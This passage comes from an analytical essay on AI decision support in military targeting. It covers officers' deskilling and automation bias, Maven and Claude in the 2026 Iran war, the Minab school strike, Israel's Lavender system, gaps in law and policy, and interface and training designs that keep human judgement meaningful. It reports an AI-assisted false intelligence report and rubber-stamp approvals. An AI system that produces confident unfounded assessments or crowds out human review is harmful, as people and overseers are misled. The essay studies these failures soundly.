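Some military writers fear that software will also affect officers' ability to command. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that AI changes the conditions in which commanders form their judgement as well as how they exercise it. They draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the French term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. In their view, commanders develop this ability through education, operational experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves. An officer who regularly defers to software gets less of that practice.

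Brittain-Hale and Soldaat offer an argument but no measurements of officers, so their case depends on whether each step holds. Applied to staff work, the steps are that intuition comes from practice, that staff work provides the practice, that software takes the work away, and that nothing replaces it. The first step is well supported. Klein's fire commanders recognised situations from long experience. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had disagreed for years about how far to trust intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only when the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has had plenty of practice with feedback.

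By that standard, some staff tasks build skill better than others. A junior officer who calculates how long a brigade takes to cross a river finds out during the exercise whether the answer was right, and after enough crossings will sense when a plan is too optimistic. The same officer may draft three courses of action for a commander who picks one, and never learn how the other two would have gone. Software that took over the drafting would therefore remove less training than it appears to, while software that took over the crossing estimates could remove more, even though estimates look more routine.

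Probasco's research on the XVIII Airborne Corps reports that about 20 people using Maven did targeting work comparable to what a cell of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if those 20 become very good at the work, the force has far fewer people from whom to choose its next senior targeting officers.

To test the claim about intuition, researchers would have to follow officers with similar records for several years, some in headquarters where software does most of the staff work and some where people do it. They would then have all the officers solve unfamiliar problems without software, and have experienced commanders score the answers without knowing which kind of headquarters each officer came from. If the claim is true, officers from the automated headquarters should do worse, and the gap should widen over time. The claim would be much weaker if a few weeks of practice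 closed the gap.

Early results from such a study could be falsely reassuring. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The officers who supervise targeting software in 2026 mostly learned the work without it, so their performance is weak evidence of how well officers who use it from the start will perform.

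### Moral skill

In papers from 2013 and 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that good moral judgement is also partly a skill. Following the tradition of Aristotle, she holds that people acquire it by repeatedly facing moral choices and learning from them. Technology that takes over those choices can therefore cause moral deskilling. In the armed forces, she argues, autonomous weapons might deprive soldiers of the practice they need to become people who can be trusted with force. She also thinks technology could improve moral skill if people designed and used it for that purpose.

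Vallor was mostly concerned with machines that act by themselves. Decision support leaves the final choice to the commander, but it can still reduce moral practice, because much of the moral skill in targeting lies in noticing things. A legal adviser working through a target folder may wonder why there are bicycles outside a supposed barracks and ask whether children go there. If the software supplies a finished casualty estimate, the adviser gets practice in weighing that estimate against the military advantage, but less in discovering what it leaves out.

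The claim is true only if people get better at moral judgement by doing this work, and get worse, or never become good, when software does part of it. Researchers could test the second condition by giving officers a folder containing a morally important detail that nothing flags, such as the bicycles, and recording who asks about it. If officers who had long relied on prepared estimates asked less often than similar officers who hadn't, that would support Vallor's claim. Greater disagreement about whether a strike was justified would not be enough, because experienced and conscientious officers already disagree about that.

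The first condition is doubtful in war. Soldiers who make many decisions about killing may become more discerning, but they may also become numb to it or learn their unit's bad habits. Feedback is also poor, because those who approve a strike often never find out who was in the building. Such practice might not build much moral skill, in which case soldiers would have less of it to lose when they use software. Vallor's claim is plausible but has less evidence than the claim about technical skill.

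### What could replace the lost practice

One proposed way to maintain officers' skills is to use the time automation saves for harder practice. A simulator can present ten ambiguous targets in a morning and reveal the right answer each time, which is better feedback than many analysts get in a year of real work. Bainbridge accepts the use of simulators, but also suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She adds that simulators can't cover faults nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems.

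Some evidence suggests that operators use the time automation frees to think. In a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots reported planning more deeply under autopilot during an aircraft emergency, presumably because they didn't also have to fly. They planned less deeply in bad weather, which the autopilot was handling. The argument that automation gives operators more time to think is convincing about what armed forces could do, but a headquarters that uses the saved hours to process more targets gets none of that benefit.

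Another reply is that some skills become obsolete and can be dropped. Few people would want bombardiers to work out release points by hand because a bombsight might fail. A skill can be dropped safely if the machine will work whenever someone would have needed the skill, or if its failure does little harm, provided nobody needs the skill to check the machine or to learn something else. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. Image reading is more clearly a skill to keep, because analysts need it to notice when the detector has mistaken a tractor for a launcher.

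Operators can also learn from an aid. Minkyu Shin and his colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves by professional players of the board game Go, from 1950 to 2021. The moves improved after programs began to beat the best humans in 2016, and players also tried more new ideas. Similarly, software could show a planner an option the staff would have missed, such as using a satellite instead of a crewed aircraft, and the planner might think of it without the software next time.

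Teaching operators and assisting them can conflict, however. People remember material better when they have to think about its meaning, and Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who only wanted working code learned little from the assistant, though it could have explained the code to them. Go players have an advantage because they study with a computer but play their matches without one. Staff officers whose software drafts the real plans get practice planning without it only if someone schedules that practice.

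## Human approval at high speed and large scale

An officer who can still judge a target also needs time to do so and the authority to refuse. Premise 6 is that operators and commanders have both. The hardest recent test of this premise is the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American staffs approved thousands of targets in that war. Much of what outsiders know about those approvals comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so the evidence is weaker than a published inquiry would provide.

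### Maven and the first day in Iran

Palantir, an American software company, makes the Maven Smart System. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, and has included Anthropic's language model Claude. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status, and that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

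Accounts differ on how much AI "supported" targeting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference between a suggested target and a point of interest may be small for an officer with hundreds to review.

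*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month, an average of about 400 a day after the first day.

The usual figure for the labour Maven saves is Probasco's comparison of 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps with more than 2,000 in Iraq, which was made before the war. Kahn and colleagues add that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The two staffs differ in size by about the same factor, so this may be the same saving described in another way.

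Suppose 20 people handled 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping. They would have about 29 person-minutes per target. If an intelligence officer, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander all had to look at every target, each of them would have less than six minutes to do so. A staff of 2,000 would have 48 person-hours per target.

An article in War on the Rocks gives a much shorter time, about 86 seconds per decision, by dividing a day by 1,000 strikes. That figure would be correct if one commander approved every strike, one after another. Ten commanders working in parallel would have over 14 minutes for each decision.

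None of these figures describes what happened on the day. No public source seems to give the number of people who reviewed the Iranian targets, and staffs had prepared many of them long before. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that the US has compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise and reviewers check again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Counting only the final day therefore leaves out most of the work of preparing and reviewing targets.

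But evidence gathered early can go out of date before anyone uses it. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once analysts list a building as a possible target, it might go unreviewed until a commander considers striking it. All checks that need current information then fall in the last few days, when the staff is busiest.

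### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, while it was in session. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, but Iranian state media report at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

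President Trump at one point blamed Iran for the airstrike on an Iranian school. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry has since found the US responsible, as NPR confirmed in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to hold the US directly responsible, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The changes were visible in public satellite images. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly used that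 record to set the coordinates.

These facts are well established, but the explanations for why nobody caught the error are less certain because they come from leaks. An analyst reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule.

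CNN reported in July 2026 that commanders also had a direct warning. Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed rechecking, but commanders set the alerts aside, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later. Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", according to the network's report on KEYT.

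The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's report, the most detailed public account of the strike. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, so staffs had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school site and were confident that it was military. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

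Five reviews give little more protection than one if all five reviewers rely on the same label and nobody checks it. If each reviewer instead checked the site independently and would miss such an error one time in five, all five would miss it about three times in 10,000. Adding people to the approval chain would not have helped unless one of them had a separate source or the job of finding one.

The commanders had far more time than the Patriot crew, who had one minute. The US was choosing when to begin the war, and a fixed building would still be there a few days later. If comparing each site with a recent image and a public map takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 person-hours, or about two days for 20 people on 12-hour shifts. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a short delay or a shorter list would have made the check possible.

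If CNN's account is right, the commanders had the authority to wait and a reason to do so. The analyst who noticed the school could not stop the strike, because the note never reached anyone who could. Premise 6 was therefore false for the people below the commanders. It was true for the commanders themselves, but that did not prevent the strike, since a person with the time and power to refuse can still decide that speed matters more.

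### What part did Maven play?

In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. An official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise blamed an intelligence error about the target's location. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions.

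Later accounts attribute a larger role in the strike to software. According to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, investigators concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven, Palantir's software, to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

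Palantir could be right about what its product did, and the investigators could also be right that relying on it did harm. There is no public evidence that a model misread an image of the school or chose the building by itself. People left the record uncorrected, and people approved the strike. But some of them may have checked less because they thought the software was checking, which would be an error of omission.

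Central Command has since changed its procedures. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report, describes dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and AI checks on how a building is used. Some defence officials privately warned that a similar mistake was still likely.

A comparison with public maps would probably have caught this error, because the school had been online for years. The same check would be less useful for a warehouse that became a shelter last week. More alerts also won't help if commanders may dismiss them, as they reportedly dismissed the earlier ones.

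The full investigation might settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg in October 2026 that it had been nearly complete for several months and that the Pentagon meant to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. Lawmakers in both houses of Congress drafted bills to force its release. It does not appear to have come out by late November.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

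Software can also mislead a commander without nominating a target. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that during the Iran war the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says that military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and that one source thought it had almost started a war.

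Little else is public. CNN didn't report which software the analyst used, what the analyst asked it, or how anyone found the error. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but it is hard to know without learning what evidence the analyst had and ignored. If the analyst had no other information about the cargo and presented a guess with unfounded confidence, that would be a different mistake.

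Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where its data came from. A senior officer reading a well-written report has the same difficulty, and more time to reread it would not reveal that the cargo was imaginary.

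Time may have helped in another way. Boarding a ship takes much longer than firing a missile, and somebody found the mistake during the preparations. A similar false report about a building on a strike list could have led to an attack before anyone had reason to check it again.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

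The officers also said they often acted as a "rubber stamp", although checks had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, the software misidentified about 3,700 of them. Even if 20 seconds is enough to confirm that someone is male, doing so would catch almost none of those errors, because a man wrongly marked as a fighter would pass the check.

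A headquarters would want quick checks because they save time. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, citing a later investigation by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

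No published records establish how long officers spent on each name. The testimony of six officers is serious evidence that some approvals were very quick, but six accounts are too few to show how often this happened. A military's description of its own rules is also not proof that staff followed them.

The reply from Kahn and colleagues also leaves part of the criticism unanswered. If commanders accepted a lower level of confidence, they made the high-level judgement in advance for thousands of people. A lower threshold adds the people about whom the evidence is weakest, and their cases most need a slow review.

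### More time for each decision, or more decisions

Critics of fast targeting argue that people who approve targets without time, information or the power to refuse aren't exercising judgement, whatever their formal role. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar case to Congress in September 2026. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that people under time pressure can hardly verify the recommendations independently.

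Keating cites Stanislav Petrov as someone whose judgement did count. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors, and the alarm turned out to be false. He had only minutes, but he knew that the warning system was new and thought a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles. A few minutes can be enough for someone who has a reason to doubt the machine and is able to act on that doubt.

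Defenders answer that software gives people time, and Admiral Cooper has pointed to the hours or days of work it saves. If staff no longer gather the evidence by hand, a commander can spend longer interpreting it and can ask for more. Defenders also expect better discrimination, which is the ability to tell military targets from civilians.

A calculation shows what the disagreement about time depends on. The staff of 20 has 480 person-hours a day. Suppose that without software, assembling the evidence for each target takes four hours and judging it takes one, and that software cuts the assembly to 15 minutes.

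| How the staff uses the software | Targets a day | Assembling evidence | Judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 96 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Same number of targets | 96 | 15 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Same time for judgement | 384 | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1,000 targets | 1,000 | 15 minutes | about 14 minutes |

The defenders are right about the second row, and the critics are right about the last. The software is the same in both, and only the number of targets the commander demands differs. AI can therefore give commanders time. In the Iran war, however, they apparently demanded a great many targets, and they don't seem to have used AI to gain time on the first day.

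Some decisions need far more than 14 minutes because they aren't mainly about the target. The War on the Rocks article describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. Its example is a militant commander whom a force could lawfully kill, but who is secretly discussing a ceasefire and is about to move. Whoever decides has to weigh the risk of losing track of him against the risk of ending the talks. Software could remind staff of the talks if someone had entered that information, and the article proposes using AI to challenge recommendations in this way. That would improve the information, but a person would still have to weigh the risks and would need time to do so.

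Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. He argues that the systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success. Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This shows that 13,000 strikes in a month were not enough to win, but wars fail for many reasons, so it doesn't show that the software made the result worse.

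There is little evidence for better discrimination. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Detection software has improved a great deal since those data were collected, so they are a poor guide to the version in use in 2026. More accurate detection would also not have protected the school in Minab, because recognising a building does not show who is inside.

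*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, but the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the rise may have had little to do with the software. Still, the claim that AI has already made strikes more discriminating needs an example, and the public record doesn't seem to contain one.

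### When every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and his fellow legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that a serious problem would remain even if the defenders were right and every target was military and every approval careful. The law of armed conflict permits some attacks, but it never obliges a force to carry out all of them. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes from moral or practical restraint and sometimes because they couldn't find or strike them all.

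Software weakens the last of these limits. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human staff might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and that harm is proportionate to the military advantage, expected civilian deaths rise from 100 to 18,250 a year without any unlawful decision. This is possible because lawyers assess proportionality separately for each attack, and no rule caps total civilian deaths.

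An officer asked to approve target number 9,000 can check that it is military and that the expected harm isn't excessive, but the approval doesn't cover whether the war needs another strike. Premise 6 could therefore hold for every approval even if nobody decides how much destruction the campaign as a whole should cause.

The argument is strongest where a shortage of targets, rather than of weapons, used to limit the number of strikes. If a force was short of aircraft or bombs, a longer target list changes little. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, described something like a shortage of targets in 2023, when he said that a system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where staff used to produce 50 a year. He added that the military had attacked only half of them.

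Shereshevsky says that the argument is theoretical and that nobody knows whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. He and Shany discuss several remedies. The law could presume a strike illegal if the software helped plan it and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

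A fixed number would also sometimes forbid a strike that would prevent a much larger attack. But unlike case-by-case review, it would restore a limit that doesn't depend on how many names a staff can process.

### What the rules cover

The law already requires forces to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US clearly failed to do this at Minab, even if nobody meant to hit a school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, says nobody went back to ask whether the site was still military and whether civilians were there.

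Speed affects what is "feasible". A crew under missile attack can't study old satellite images and isn't expected to. A headquarters that has chosen to strike 1,000 targets in a day is also short of time, but it created the shortage. If a self-imposed shortage counted as an excuse, a force could reduce its legal duties by attacking faster.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" only for weapon systems. The requirement depends on a system's role in selecting and engaging targets, so it does not cover Maven, which only provides recommendations before a person makes the decision.

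This made sense when the main worry was a weapon that fires by itself. In 2026, oddly, a drone that can pick out and attack a single radar needs a special policy review, while software that helps prioritise 1,000 targets does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support. They would have the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement, require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, keep readable logs of how the software reached its output, and conduct legal reviews of the software itself.

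Logs and a named person would make it easier to establish afterwards what went wrong, which months of leaks about Minab have failed to do. The demand for careful review is harder to enforce. Without a minimum time or a limit on the number of targets, a command could call a six-minute review careful. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for more concrete measures after grave harm to civilians: a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public account. In June 2026 the president ordered a review of the directive, which was due in September. The review was an opportunity to close the gap, but the order's emphasis on speed gave critics little reason to expect that.

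International rules have a similar gap. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US launched in 2023 and nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, does cover decision support. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve the use of military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. But the declaration isn't binding, and training would not have improved the database the Minab reviewers used.

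Talks on binding rules take place mainly in a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft text of May 2025 would have states take steps to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The group was due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Even if the group agreed a treaty, it would mostly concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

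The US and China agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover what software may contribute to the intelligence those people receive, so a false report about a ship's cargo would not have broken it.

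## Design and training that keep the decision with the operator

An armed force can redesign its screens and retrain its staff without waiting for governments to agree on rules, which may take years. Researchers have tested several such changes. Most reduce one kind of error, but nearly all take time, so they are hardest to use in a headquarters that has little to spare.

### Software that criticises the operator's plan

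With a critiquing system, the operator works out a solution and the software looks for mistakes in it. Most decision-support systems reverse these roles, proposing an answer for the operator to check. In a 2003 report, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, described how critiquing software takes in a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution, then returns a critique. The centre recommends this approach for open-ended problems, where nobody can program everything that matters, and for users who don't want to hand over their decisions.

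A critiquing system can be useful even if it covers very little. A program with data only on weather and infrared sensors couldn't plan an air raid, but it could warn a planner that cloud will hide the target. Operators using a critiquing system also form their own view of the situation before the software contributes. This avoids the problem Layton and his colleagues found with pilots, whose assessment changed when they saw the computer's route first. Delegation through plays also lets operators form their own view first.

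*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes a study in which medical technologists had to identify the antibodies present in blood samples. One group worked through four cases with a critiquing system, and another worked through the same cases without decision support. The group with the system misdiagnosed fewer cases, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than five times in a million if the system had no effect.

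This is strong evidence that criticism is better than no help. It doesn't show that criticism is better than a recommendation, because no group received one. Antibody identification also has a right answer, which much of a commander's work lacks.

The main drawback of a critiquing system is that it saves little labour, because operators still have to do the work. Operators may also take a lack of criticism as approval, although the system checked only what its designers included. Listing the checks the system ran, and those it couldn't run, would make this mistake less likely.

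### Advice that comes after the operator's answer

A simpler measure is to keep the recommendation but delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of questions.

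Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them after a 30-second wait, after giving their own answer, or only on request. The three kinds of delay didn't differ significantly in their effects, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
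| Followed the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the advice cut over-reliance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice late still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the delay must have made participants less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they got about 72 percent of those questions right with immediate advice and 67 percent with delayed advice. Delaying advice therefore makes sense where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, as in nominating targets.

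Participants found the delayed designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. An armed force that chose software based on operators' preferences could easily pick the less safe version.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews several of them. In a 2023 study by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, radiologists and cardiologists were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's advice first, but wrong advice also influenced them more. When the doctors answered first, some stuck to their answer despite good advice, and others became complacent after the AI agreed with them.

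Ujué Agudo and her colleagues found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. Shiye Cao and colleagues found that the AI's answer had more influence when people had less time to decide, and that people trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look before seeing it. Requiring an analyst to answer before the AI does is therefore unlikely to help much if the analyst has only three seconds to answer.

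### Showing the evidence, its age and its uncertainty

The Navy's prototype display, which listed the evidence for and against a threat, helped expert teams understand the situation. The officers who reviewed the school in Minab also needed to know how old their evidence was. A screen could show separate dates for the last observation of the site and the last edit to the record. Otherwise, an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake today could make a ten-year-old observation look new.

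The software could also change a building's label from "military" to "unverified" once the evidence is older than a limit the commander sets, which would be harder to overlook than a date in small type. No published experiment seems to have tested whether either measure changes what officers approve. Both are inexpensive and address a known failure, but commanders can dismiss them, as they reportedly dismissed the alerts before the Minab strike.

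Displays of uncertainty have helped less than one might expect. In one version of the meal experiment, participants who received immediate advice also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. Their performance showed no statistically significant improvement over that of participants who saw only the explanation.

A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that answers marked 90 percent are right about nine times in ten. It must also apply to the question the operator is trying to answer. Software might correctly report 98 percent confidence that an image shows the building in the database but have no recent data on who uses that building. If the screen shows "98%" beside "naval barracks", the officer will probably take it as confidence that the building is a barracks. A better screen would show the confidence in the match and, on a separate line, the date when someone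 last confirmed the building's use.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

Explaining a system's recommendations may make the system more acceptable, but often fails to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Romeo and Conti concluded this from a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total.

In one of the studies, radiologists saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of a mammogram that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

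Changing the length of an explanation doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of personnel selection, complex explanations overloaded people.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI under some conditions. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so easy explanations are most valuable when the task is hard.

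This may explain why the results differ. An explanation is likely to help if it lets people spot a wrong answer more easily than they could solve the problem themselves. Someone can trace a suggested path through a maze and see whether it runs into a wall. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the software, but a radiologist still has to work out whether the tissue there is diseased.

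If a system flags a suspected rocket launcher and explains only that it was "identified from shape, size and location", the analyst has nothing to check. Showing the object beside photographs of a launcher and a crane lorry, with the differences marked, would let the analyst test the label in a few seconds. It would also show that the object could be a crane lorry, which a list of reasons for "launcher" would not.

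Designers also have to avoid making it too easy for operators to accept a system's recommendations without checking them. In a study of 93 people selecting job candidates, those who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Showing a single overall score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality reduced checking, although it didn't measurably reduce decision quality. Telling participants that the AI could make errors increased checking.

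People's own accounts of how explanations affect them are a poor guide to the actual effects. In research from the National Intelligence University (2023), participants reported relying more on an AI's advice when it came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase. The Israeli finding that detail made soldiers more willing to approve strikes also doesn't show that they approved the right ones.

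### Where to set an alarm

Detection software typically gives each object a score and alerts the analyst when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the software misses fewer real targets but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 19 | 14 |
| Launchers missed | 1 | 6 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 98 | 10 |
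| Share of alerts that are right | 16% | 58% |
| Time to check all alerts at 5 minutes each | 9 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours |

The low threshold looks better if missing a launcher is very dangerous. However, analysts who find that five in six alerts are false may start skipping some. If they open alerts at random, they need to open about 74 percent to find 14 launchers, the number they would find by opening every alert under the high threshold. If they open only half, they will find nine or ten.

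Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means taking no precautions when there is no alert. Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, used this distinction to model how drone pilots respond to imperfect automation. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested it with 68 people who monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Some aids mostly missed collisions, and others mostly raised false alarms.

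Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions, and relied more on the aid that tended to raise false alarms. Both kinds of error reduced their trust by a similar amount. The researchers had made the errors equally noticeable, so the difference in behaviour didn't arise simply because false alarms are usually easier to notice than misses.

This pattern is mostly sensible. In the launcher example, an alert is much more likely to be right under the high threshold, so operators have more reason to comply with it. The absence of an alert is more reliable under the low threshold, where only one of the 883 unflagged vehicles is a launcher, compared with six of 976 under the high threshold.

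The effects may be weaker in fielded systems than in the experiment. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) describes what appears to be the same study, in which the imperfect aids were right 70 percent of the time. Yamani calls error rates of around 30 percent unrealistically high. An aid that fails once in a thousand cases gives operators far fewer chances to learn how it fails.

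A targeting system probably needs different thresholds for different alerts. An analyst loses a few minutes if the software wrongly flags a possible clinic, but people may die if it misses a real one, so the threshold for warnings about protected sites should be low, as long as staff have time to check them. Wrongly nominating a target can also kill people, which is a reason to require much stronger evidence before the software puts a building on a strike list.

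### Practice with an aid that fails

Operators could learn how an aid fails before they depend on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half the students also experienced failures in training, when the aid missed two of ten faults.

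In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80 percent failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had learned from one real failure what the others learned in training, but in targeting, that first failure could be a strike on a school.

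The training didn't help students reject a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong, as in the strong form of automation bias.

An earlier experiment by the same research group found the opposite pattern. Students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters. An imagery analyst should see the software both label a tractor as a launcher and fail to flag a clinic.

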